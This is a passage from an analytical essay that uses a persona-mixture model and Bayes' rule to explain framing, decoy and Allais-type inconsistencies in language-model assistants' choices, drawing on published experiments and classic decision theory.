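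Engineers can also build the dependence in deliberately. *Mixture-of-Personas*, the system that draws a persona according to learned weights, computes those weights from the input. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* motivates this with film reviews: an art-house film may attract relatively more reviews from critics, and an action film more from casual viewers. A component called a gate turns the input x and each persona description into a list of numbers and computes a score s_k(x) for how well they match. The weight of persona k is then

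exp(s_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x))

Training adjusts the gate to make the observed human responses as probable as possible, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

Under this formula, the odds between two personas depend only on the difference between their scores. If the input contained a menu, and adding D raised the thrifty persona's score by 1.25 relative to the executive's, the odds of the thrifty persona over the executive would rise by a factor of about 3.5, as in the travel example. The designers tested the system on news articles and on film and restaurant reviews, but not on menus. In those tests, it matched human text better than rival prompting methods. The system shows that context-dependent persona weights are easy to build and useful for imitating a population, but an ordinary chatbot has no separate gate whose weights a researcher could read.

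Whether an ordinary model's behaviour follows Bayes' rule is something experiments can address. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked small post-trained models whether particular statements were things they would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges answered in the manner of some persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. In Bayesian terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona is the sum of a starting value and the evidence from the examples:

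log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b, γ and α are fitted constants, and this α has nothing to do with Manzini and Mariotti's. The predicted and actual probabilities of answering in character had an average correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fit.

This strongly supports the broad outline of the account. However, the fit is to average behaviour, and it treats each case as a contest between one persona and everything else. In strict Bayesian updating, independent examples would each add the same amount to the log odds, but Bigelow and colleagues had to let later examples count for less. Their examples also show the persona's opinions directly, which an extra train on a list does not.

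*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for persona weights inside a model. The researchers showed a post-trained model statements in the voice of one of three personas, then described its internal state as a combination of three persona directions, with coefficients that add up to 1. By the end, the coefficient for the persona used in the statements averaged 0.96. These coefficients do not necessarily represent persona weights. Nobody knows what prior weights a pre-trained model gives to its personas, so the researchers could not check whether the coefficients match what Bayes' rule would give. The fitting procedure also allowed negative coefficients, and probabilities cannot be negative.

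### One Assistant or several

These mechanisms matter less if post-training has left a single character making all the choices, which is roughly the view of Kang and colleagues. Developers want a consistent voice and substantially similar answers to the same prompt. When Kang and colleagues told post-trained models to play the user, the models' text scored substantially lower on resemblance to human text. This result fits their view, but it again concerns voices rather than preferences.

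The effect of an added option depends on how concentrated the persona weights are. The next table shows the effect in the travel example for different starting weights, if listing D multiplies the odds by 3.5.

| Thrifty persona's weight without D | Weight with D | Rise in T, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 30 |
| 10% | 28% | 18 |
| 5% | 16% | 11 |
| 1% | 3% | 2 |

The decoy effect can still be sizeable when the executive persona is at 95%, but at 99% it would be hard to detect without many repetitions. An assistant that always gives its most probable answer would book the flight in all but the first case. If the thrifty persona starts at 1%, listing D would have to multiply that persona's odds by more than 99 to change the booking.

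Marks and colleagues reply, in effect, that the Assistant is a distribution over personas that each conversation can still shift. They say explicitly that it need not be one coherent persona across contexts. This is their theory, not a measurement of how wide the distribution is.

Bayes' rule suggests where the range of Assistants might be wide, because training examples narrow it only in the traits they bear on. Thousands of examples of refusing to help with weapons would be strong evidence against a malicious Assistant, but they would hardly distinguish an Assistant that values an hour at 20 pounds from one that values it at 100. A model could therefore be very predictable about harmful requests and still have widely spread persona weights when choosing between trains and flights.

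Gilg and colleagues replaced the Assistant's preferences by describing a different persona in the prompt. Their model has no separate channel for the developer's instructions, so they put the description at the start of the user's message, just before the tasks. Ordinary text in the place where a user might list some trains was thus enough to call up a different set of preferences, although each description was a whole paragraph about the character.

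Less explicit cues can also shift the persona. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far a model is acting as its default Assistant, and finds that movement along it predicts "persona drift" into uncharacteristic behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations are one trigger of this drift. An emotional conversation is still a much stronger cue than one extra train in a list of options.

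Even if the objection is right, the derivation can still apply. Kang and colleagues accept that a post-trained model's goals vary with the context even if its personality does not, and goals determine a booking. The Assistant could keep the same polite voice while choosing as if to save money on one request and time on the next. Since a persona here is a character with stable preferences, those count as two personas, and the derivation applies to them unchanged. One Assistant revising its guess about what the user wants could produce the same behaviour, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in an experiment.

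## How wording and question format can reverse a preference

Rewording a request is a more direct test of whether the persona weights shift than adding an option, because it changes only the text, while adding an option also changes what the assistant can choose. If the options stay the same and every persona has stable preferences, only a shift in the persona weights can change how often the assistant books each option.

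### Two kinds of reversal

In a frame reversal, new wording switches which of two options the assistant prefers. Suppose a request lists the fares and times of the train T and the flight O, then adds that the train saves 120 pounds. A second version adds instead that the flight saves three hours. Both facts follow from the list, so neither remark adds information about the options. But people who care about money probably mention saving it more often. Suppose the two personas start out equally likely, the remark about money is 7/3 times as common in the thrifty persona's texts as in the executive's, and the remark about time is 7/3 times as common in the executive's. By Bayes' rule, the thrifty persona's weight is 0.7 after the first remark and 0.3 after the second. The assistant therefore books the train 70% of the time with the first wording and 30% with the second, even though each persona's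 preference is the same in both cases.

For any option x on menu A and any two frames f and g,

P(x | A, f) − P(x | A, g) = Σ_k [w_k(A, f) − w_k(A, g)] p_k(x | A)

With fixed weights the right-hand side is zero, so even a small effect of wording rules out a fixed-weight mixture. The limit derived for added options also applies to frames, so the probability of x can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two sets of weights. For frames, the limit covers decreases as well as increases, and the personas don't need to be regular.

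The formula assumes that wording doesn't affect any single persona's choices. If the model simulates a persona who is swayed by a remark about savings, the bookings could change even though the weights stay the same.

An elicitation reversal occurs when someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Suppose the traveller has 180 pounds to spend, so the choice is between a train ticket with 120 pounds left over and a flight ticket with nothing left over. The thrifty persona values the train package 60 pounds more highly, and the executive persona values the flight 180 pounds more highly. If the thrifty persona has a weight of 0.7 when the traveller asks "Which should I book?" but 0.3 when the traveller asks "What is each of these worth?", the assistant usually chooses the train but usually prices the flight higher.

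A fixed mix of personas can produce a very similar pattern. With the thrifty persona's weight at 0.7 for both questions, the assistant chooses the train 70% of the time. But the average price it gives for the flight is 12 pounds higher, because the executive persona prefers the flight three times as strongly as the thrifty persona prefers the train. A researcher who compared the most frequent choice with the average price would wrongly report a change in preferences. It would be safer to ask for both prices in one answer and count how often the train gets the higher one. For a fixed mix, this should also be 70%.

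The experiment by Ford and colleagues avoids this problem because both of its questions, one about maximum prices and one about price differences, are answered in dollar amounts. If every persona counts each dollar equally and reports its valuations accurately, the average answers from a fixed mix of personas must agree across the two questions, whatever the weights. The large mismatches between the answers therefore rule out a fixed mix of such personas.

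### One ranking for each frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model choices that depend on presentation with a function c(A, f), which gives the option chosen from menu A in frame f. A frame is observable information, such as the order of candidates on a ballot, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. In what they call a Salient Consideration function, each frame triggers one ranking, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked available option. This is the persona account with all the weight on one persona in each frame. Choices within a frame satisfy contraction consistency, and conflicts appear only between frames.

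An observer who ignores the frames can see a pattern that no transitive preference relation explains. In Salant and Rubinstein's example, a person picks the best option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad mood, so the middle of three options is sometimes chosen from a pair but never from all three. The travel assistant would do the same with the express train described earlier, which both personas rank between T and the flight. If some wordings bring out one persona and some the other, the assistant sometimes books the express when the only alternative is T, and sometimes when it is the flight, but never when all three are available.

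A chooser can have a separate ranking for each frame without having a separate character for each. For example, Salant and Rubinstein's class includes a chooser with one set of tastes who gives a bonus to whichever option is marked as the default. Describing this chooser as a different persona for every default would be possible but not very informative. The class excludes a chooser who looks at only the first two options on a list. This chooser can pick y from {x, y, z} without looking at z, then pick z from {y, z}. That violates contraction consistency within a single frame, so an experimenter can detect it by varying the menu while keeping the wording fixed, provided the persona weights don't depend on the menu.

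Salant and Rubinstein also warn against treating relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who recommends different men to different women is not being inconsistent. This is a serious problem for experiments on assistants, because almost anything users say about themselves is evidence of what they want.

### Cues for pleasure and for practicality

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports the largest direct test of how wording changes a model's purchases. A language model wrote five versions of each of 100 products, such as chef's knives, with rising price and quality. Each question offered a standard version and the next one up, the premium version, and was asked with the options in both orders. The question followed either a neutral sentence or a cue from one of five pairs, which suggested buying for pleasure or for a practical purpose.

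| Type of cue | Pleasure | Practical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about the product, considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out one without overpaying |
| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card, any balance kept | Current account, any balance kept |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
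| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

This gave 8,800 questions. Versions with slightly different prices or qualities brought the total to about 140,000 for each model. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Every model chose the premium product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The cue about a treat had the largest effect, a 248% increase over its practical counterpart, and the payment cue had the smallest, at 36%. With neutral wording, the models' choices were on average 2.8 times closer to those they made after pleasure cues than to those after practical cues, so most of the gap came from practical cues making the models less likely to choose premium products.

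Not all of these cues are frames in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. A shopper who mentions a treat is giving information about what would be a good purchase, and a helpful assistant should take it into account. The payment cue is closest to being irrelevant, because the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. Its effect is some evidence of true framing, though of a much smaller framing effect than the headline result suggests.

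Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues. In this theory, people first classify a problem by its resemblance to past ones, and the category then determines how much attention they pay to each feature. Someone who sees jam as a luxury should become more sensitive to its quality and less sensitive to its price. Sun and colleagues could measure these sensitivities for the ten models whose answer probabilities were available. Both sensitivities changed in the predicted direction in 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue type, compared with the 25% expected if each direction were random. Both changed in the opposite direction in 12% of combinations, and only one changed as predicted in the remaining 62%.

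The models' choices responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price cut premium choices by an average of 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. After both kinds of cue, higher prices made all the models less likely to choose an option, and better quality made them more likely to choose it.

### How persona weights could produce this pattern

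A mixture of personas can shift choices this way if the personas differ in how much they like premium products in general but agree on how to trade price against quality. Sun and colleagues do not make this calculation, so here it is. Suppose that persona k's log odds of choosing the premium product are

b_k + α_Q Q − α_P R

where Q and R are the logarithms of the quality ratio and the price ratio. The baseline taste b_k differs between personas, and the sensitivities α_Q and α_P don't. Let p_k be the probability that persona k chooses the premium product, and P the probability for the whole mixture. Differentiating the mixture's log odds shows that its sensitivities to quality and price are α_Q F and α_P F, where

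F = Σ_k w_k p_k (1 − p_k) / [P (1 − P)]

Shifting the weights therefore multiplies both sensitivities by the same factor. The table gives an example with a frugal persona that chooses the premium product 12% of the time and an indulgent one that chooses it 88% of the time.

| Weights (frugal, indulgent) | Premium choices | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 27% | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 73% | 0.53 |

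Premium choices nearly triple from the first row to the last, while the model's sensitivities to quality and price are unchanged. From the first row to the second, both sensitivities fall by about a fifth. The human theory predicts that sensitivity to quality rises while sensitivity to price falls, and neither comparison shows this pattern.

This fits the most common result in the experiment. 62% of the combinations matched the human theory on only one feature, which means they became either more sensitive to both price and quality or less sensitive to both. Explaining the other 38% would require personas who differ in how they trade price against quality, as the thrifty and executive personas differ over price and time.

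But personas are not the only possible explanation for this pattern. A single chooser would produce the same numbers if it liked premium products more after a pleasure cue and also became more or less decisive. There is independent evidence that presentation affects decisiveness. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, varied the format of the options, added a mild description of the client, or had the model reason before answering. Across six models, these changes affected how decisively a model chose and the dollar values its choices implied, but not the direction of its preferences.

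### Does the context select a way of seeing the problem?

Although the sensitivities did not follow the human theory, Sun and colleagues found three signs that the models were classifying the purchase in some way. They put eight example questions about other products, without answers, before a neutral question. Premium choices rose from 49% to 74% as the number of examples with pleasure cues rose from zero to eight. Cues also had the largest effects on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints, and had larger effects when the model had been less certain of its answer to the neutral question.

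The persona account can explain all three results. On this account, the eight examples are evidence about who is shopping, even though they contain no choices. A cue should make little difference when the product already indicates which persona is choosing, or when the personas would make the same choice anyway. But Sun and colleagues point out that other theories could make the same predictions, and that similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism. Their results support the idea that context selects a way of viewing the purchase, but do not show whether it also selects a persona.

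More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues, as they should be if these effects came from limited processing power. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect, and increased it for two of the four. Reasoning made all four change their sensitivities as people do, but only for the cue that practically told them what to focus on.

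Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer the user's preferences from context, citing the persona selection model. This could explain why GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the most sensitive, since a more capable model may be better at working out what a shopper wants. If so, some of the effect would be helpful to the user rather than a mistake.

### Nudges when the goal is fixed

There is less room for such inferences when the assistant has an explicit goal. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the goal was to earn points by choosing a basket of prizes. Most prize values were hidden, and players could pay to reveal them one at a time. Cherep and colleagues compared 14 models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

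When one basket was offered as the default, people took it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't marked as the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time. The default was usually a good basket, so accepting it was often sensible, but suggested baskets were random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made before their first choice and 25% of those made afterwards. Many models accepted far more, while o3 Mini accepted a larger share of the early suggestions than people did but only 7% of the later ones.

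The points alone would not have shown these differences, because when a default was offered, nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points and people earned 175.

A change in tastes is a poor explanation for these results, since every persona that wants points should value the baskets the same way. A more deferential persona might accept more suggestions, but a shortcut in processing seems more likely, because GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning and less often than people did with a medium amount. Low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. Reasoning didn't help in Sun and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because its shopping questions have no correct answer to calculate.

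### General principles and particular choices

Models can also favour one principle when asked a general question and another when given a specific case. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) pairs 23 general questions, each setting one principle against another, with concrete scenarios. It uses ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often a model favours a principle, and compares this with how often the model's choices in the scenarios follow that principle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two frequencies differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average.

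Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to the context activating a different principle. Their formula compares the probability of each principle before and after the context appears, which is very close to persona weights with principles in place of personas. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner for either Peter or Kate, who had the same looks and income. It chose the more attractive candidate for Peter and the one with the higher income for Kate. When it was asked to explain the choice for Kate, its explanation cited compatibility and did not mention gender.

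That example changes the character, because the prompt says "You are Peter" or "You are Kate". Other scenarios change the options. For example, GPT-4.1 would swerve a car into one person to save five but not into two people to save five, which is consistent. Some of the general questions ask what people usually prioritise rather than what the model would choose. The averages therefore overstate how often wording alone reversed a preference.

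### Unrelated context and explicit personas

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that irrelevant text can shift the values a model expresses. They gave questionnaires about personal and cultural values to a version of GPT-3.5. They preceded each question with a conversation on a topic such as chess or grammar, or with a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music. In other runs they wrote the question as code. The conversation topic and the format each significantly shifted all 16 values, and the music paragraphs shifted all but three. For example, the model expressed less benevolence when the question was written in C++ than when it was part of a chat. They repeated each questionnaire with 50 random answer orders, so these effects did not come from one particular order.

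Kovač and colleagues described the model as a superposition of perspectives. They used "perspective" to cover more than characters, so even an automatically generated log file has one. This weakens the case for personas with stable preferences. A question written in C++ might make the model act as a less kind character, or it might just make the model worse at answering questionnaires.

Newer work suggests that describing a persona clearly makes a model's answers steadier. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that seven models with assigned personas described themselves consistently within and between conversations, although the stronger personas became less visible in the models' writing as conversations went on. Bayes' rule would predict the consistent self-descriptions.

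Random variation can also look like a change of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji for the same text five times, at a setting meant to keep randomness low, and more than half of the queries got inconsistent answers. Emoji choices reveal little about values, but with this much inconsistency, one answer from each context is not enough to establish a shift in values.

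Explicitly describing the user can greatly change a model's economic choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly choose between two hotel rooms costing 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. From 240 such choices, they estimated how much each model would pay for features such as access to the hotel club. They then described the user either as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything or as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible.

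| Value of club access, in Hong Kong dollars | No description | Business traveller | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 9,746 | −190 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 12,730 | 160 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | 92,562 | Always chose the cheaper room |

The figure of 92,562 dollars for breakfast and cocktails is implausibly high because the model almost stopped responding to price, which makes sense if the company is paying. The two descriptions are close to the executive and thrifty personas, but they describe the user, not the model, so the same assistant could be serving two different customers. The experiment shows how far choices can move when the prompt states whose preferences matter, but leaves open whether a subtler cue changes the persona.

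Similar descriptions abruptly changed agents' choices in an online shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Telling an agent that the user was on a tight budget, for instance, made price dominate and largely suppressed other considerations. The paper compares such profiles to categorical switches. One persona may have completely replaced another, but a modest shift in the weights could also have flipped the choice, because most of the models ran at a setting that nearly always produces the most probable answer.

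In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw that product first. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a person who always picks the top file from a pile of job applications, whatever the file contains. If the pile is in alphabetical order, an observer might mistakenly conclude that this person prefers the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. Similarly, no persona's taste in products would explain GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, because swapping the order of the products usually changed which one it bought.

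## How shifting weights break the independence axiom for gambles

An assistant often has to choose between options with uncertain outcomes, such as a cheap connection that the traveller might miss. The independence axiom applies to these choices, but people often break it. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953.

### The Allais problem

The problem has two separate choices, one between gambles 1A and 1B and one between 2A and 2B. The table also shows how two personas value the gambles. Both assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning 5 million dollars, but the cautious persona assigns 0.99 to winning 1 million dollars and the bold one assigns 0.7. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

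| Gamble | Prize in dollars | Expected utility, cautious persona | Expected utility, bold persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million for certain | 0.990 | 0.700 |
| 1B | 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 0.981 | 0.723 |
| 2A | 11% chance of 1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 0.109 | 0.077 |
| 2B | 10% chance of 5 million, 90% chance of nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |

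Many people choose 1A and 2B. The cautious persona chooses 1A and 2A, and the bold persona 1B and 2B. No expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer both 1A and 2B, because the safer gamble's advantage over the riskier one is the same in both pairs:

0.11 u(1 million) − 0.10 u(5 million) − 0.01 u(nothing)

Both gambles in the first pair include an 89% chance of 1 million dollars, and both in the second include an 89% chance of nothing. These shared parts cancel, so on the scale used here, anyone who gives 1 million dollars a utility above 10/11 (about 0.91) picks the safer gamble in both pairs, and anyone who gives it a lower utility picks the riskier one in both.

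A fixed-weight mixture of such personas therefore chooses 1A exactly as often as 2A. Both probabilities equal the total weight of the personas that assign $1 million a utility above 10/11.

Economists call a fixed distribution over expected-utility maximisers random expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, explain that Gul and Pesendorfer characterised this model in 2006, using a condition called linearity as the key axiom. For two gambles p and q, linearity requires

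P(p | {p, q}) = P(αp + (1 − α)r | {αp + (1 − α)r, αq + (1 − α)r})

This restates the independence axiom for choice probabilities, with r as the gamble mixed into both options. In the Allais problem, p is a certain 1 million dollars, q is a 10/11 chance of 5 million, and α is 0.11. The gamble r is a certain 1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

### When a sure outcome changes the persona

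Suppose that a sure outcome on the menu is evidence for the cautious persona, just as a second train was evidence for the thrifty one. The cautious persona's weight is 0.8 when the menu contains a sure outcome and 0.3 when it doesn't. The assistant then takes the sure million 80% of the time in the first pair, and the riskier gamble 70% of the time in the second. The assistant therefore violates the independence axiom even though each persona obeys it.

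An assistant that averages the personas' utilities does the same thing without any randomness. It gives 1 million dollars a utility of 0.932 in the first pair, which is above 10/11, and 0.787 in the second, which is below it, so it always chooses 1A and 2B.

The example needs strong evidence, because the odds of cautious to bold go from 3:7 to 4:1, a factor of more than nine. Shifting the cautious weight from 0.45 to 0.55 needs a factor of only about 1.5, and it would still change the most frequent choice from the riskier gamble to the safer one. The persona account doesn't determine which way the weights should move. A guaranteed sum might suggest a careful saver or a contestant on a game show. The Allais payoffs are also famous, so a model may have learned which answers usually follow them in textbooks.

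### A reference point that changes preferences

*Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) presents a similar theory for people, in which a chooser's utility function depends on the safest option available. The safer that option is, the more the chooser dislikes risk. As long as the safest option stays the same, the chooser maximises expected utility.

Lim applies this to a simpler Allais-type problem. Many people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four. If 4,000 dollars has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 3,000 dollars to have a utility above 0.8, and the second requires it to be below 0.8. Lim's chooser can satisfy both requirements because only the first pair contains a sure outcome.

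Lim proves that someone who fits this model and satisfies the independence axiom on every menu must have a single expected-utility ranking. The same is true if the person's choices are always transitive, or always satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies contraction consistency. In this model, anyone who violates independence also violates menu consistency, and vice versa.

In the persona example, suppose we add a guaranteed one dollar to the second Allais pair, and both personas prefer either gamble to the dollar. If any sure outcome raises the cautious persona's weight to 0.8, the assistant's probability of choosing 2A rises from 30% to 80%, which violates regularity. An assistant that always gives its most probable answer would also violate contraction consistency, because it would choose 2A when the dollar is offered and 2B when it isn't.

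Bleichrodt and Schmidt's 2002 model, which Lim discusses, is even closer to the persona account. It uses one utility function for choices that involve a riskless option and another for all others. This is a two-persona system in which all the weight moves at once. Lim objects that making the sure outcome very slightly uncertain would then reverse the choice, which seems implausible. Such a reversal seems less implausible for a language model, because changing "for certain" to "with a 99.9% chance" removes the words that might have pointed to a cautious persona.

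However, persona weights can depend on any part of the text, whereas Lim's reference point is always one of the options. Shifting weights also allow choosing the 80% gamble in the first pair and the 25% gamble in the second. Lim's model rules out this pattern because its chooser can only become more risk-averse when the menu grows.

Lim's theorem does not carry over to weights that can vary freely. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some. When neither of two gambles dominates the other, some expected-utility persona prefers the first and another prefers the second. With enough personas, the weights could therefore reproduce any stable ranking of gambles in pairwise choices, as long as the ranking never places a gamble above one that dominates it. Such a system could violate independence in every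 Allais problem while choosing consistently across menus. To predict that independence violations and inconsistency across menus occur together, we have to assume that something specific, such as a sure outcome, moves the weights.

### Separating a violation from noise

If a chooser's answers are partly random, its choice rates can differ between two pairs even when the axiom holds. In Lim's problem, scaling down the chances also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random errors matter more. Suppose a single noisy persona takes the sure 3,000 dollars 80% of the time, and its log odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility. It then takes the 25% gamble only 59% of the time, although its underlying preference is the same.

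Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice switches. By that standard, 41% of 143 experiments on people showed the usual effect and 7% showed the reverse.

This safeguard works for random expected utility and for one noisy persona, but not for every fixed mix of noisy personas. Suppose one persona has 60% of the weight and takes the sure 3,000 dollars 90% of the time. The other has 40% of the weight and prefers the gamble so strongly that it takes the sure sum only about once in 22,000 choices. In the scaled-down pair, each persona's log odds are a quarter as large, so the first takes the safer gamble 63% of the time and the second takes it 8% of the time. The mixture's share for the safer option drops from 54% to 41%, so the majority switches even though the weights are fixed.

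Allais's original problem avoids this difficulty. The difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so noise that depends only on that difference affects both pairs equally. If a language model chooses 1A more often than 2A, neither a fixed mix of expected-utility personas nor this kind of noise can explain the difference.

### Tests on language models

Older models violated the independence axiom in different directions. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reviews research finding that GPT-3 favoured certainty much as people do, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo showed weaker biases. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* found that a version of GPT-3.5 also broke the axiom in the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction to people.

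Puutio and Do gave Allais-type gambles to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a smaller GPT model and DeepSeek, as part of a set of tests that collected 1,600 answers. The models violated independence in 36% of cases on average, which they consider close to human results. But a fixed mix of personas can produce the same figure if each answer comes from a new draw. For example, an assistant that picks the safer gamble 76% of the time in both pairs will give mismatched answers about 36% of the time. The direction of the mismatches is more informative than their total, because this fixed mix would split them evenly between 1A with 2B and 1B with 2A, while the shifting weights in the example above would produce 1A with 2B in 56% of paired answers and 1B with 2A in only 6%.

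In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the independence axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that did not. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) summarises the results by saying that violations are widespread but reasoning substantially reduces them.

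These violations may have little to do with attitudes to risk. Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain in the independence test. Their example is a choice between a 67% chance of 30 dollars and a 67% chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise either way. Every persona that prefers more money to less would take the first option, so shifting between such personas could not produce the wrong answer. A model that gets this question wrong has probably failed to follow the instruction or to compare the numbers.

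Another part of their study shows how much context can change a model's willingness to gamble. When choosing between a gamble and a sure sum with reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. When told to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, and when told to pretend to be angry, it sometimes took gambles worth less than the sure sum. But these prompts explicitly told the model to play a character, and every choice included a sure sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sure sum itself changes the character.

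Many newer models may show no Allais effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with a chooser that always maximises the expected payoff. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with that chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for much of the difference. A model that maximises the expected payoff would choose 1B and 2B, because 1B is worth 1.39 million dollars on average, and 2B is worth 500,000 dollars against 110,000 for 2A. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so this is a prediction about the Allais problem and not a result.

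*Utility Engineering* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared the utility that fits a model's choices about a gamble with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes, and found smaller gaps in larger models. But a small average gap does not rule out Allais choices, because the gambles in each pair can be very close in value. For the cautious persona, 1A's value is only 0.009 higher than 1B's.

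### Shifting weights or one unusual preference

None of these experiments distinguishes shifting persona weights from a single stable preference that breaks the axiom. The most familiar preference of this kind involves probability weighting, in which a chooser treats probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. A chooser who cares more about the drop from 100% to 99% than about the drop from 11% to 10% can choose both 1A and 2B without any shift in persona weights. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a related analysis of Allais choices in general, which keeps the independence axiom and rejects the assumption that the chooser has a complete ranking of the options.

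Several studies fit probability weighting to models' choices. Tak and colleagues found almost no distortion in Qwen3-4B's normal answers and a very large one when it played a frightened character. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), theories with probability weighting or loss aversion fitted best for eight of nine models. When a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, most of the models gambled between 11% and 38% of the time. An ordinary cautious persona would also prefer the sure sum, so this preference alone doesn't violate the independence axiom. Differences between the study's simulated participants may also explain some of the choices.

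Adding the guaranteed dollar to the options could test this. Under the usual form of probability weighting, a chooser values each gamble separately, so adding a dollar that nobody wants should not affect the choice between 2A and 2B. If it makes 2A more popular, a single stable ranking cannot explain the result, although one character with Lim's changing risk aversion still could. The test would have to vary the order and labels of the options, because in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the models with the strongest bias towards particular labels were also among the worst at ignoring irrelevant options.

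Another approach is to change the persona directly, and one experiment with older models comes close to this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The models' answers became only modestly more rational. If the biases had come mainly from uncertainty about which persona was answering, naming a rational one should have removed most of them. However, a model may play a rational investor badly and calculate no better than before.

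## How economists and psychologists explain the same effects in people

Marketing researchers found decoy and compromise effects in people decades before anyone tested a language model, and most of their explanations involve a single chooser. A model that shows a decoy effect could therefore have picked up a human habit, without any change of persona. When researchers assign people to menus at random, much the same mix of people faces every menu, so a change in who is choosing can't explain a decoy effect unless each person contains several choosers. Random assignment doesn't rule out a change of persona in a language model, because the menu is part of the text that sets the persona weights.

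### Decoys and compromises in the classroom

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In one example, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its rival cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40.

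Across groups of students who saw different menus, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share among them fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues attribute this much smaller effect within the same people to students repeating their earlier answers.

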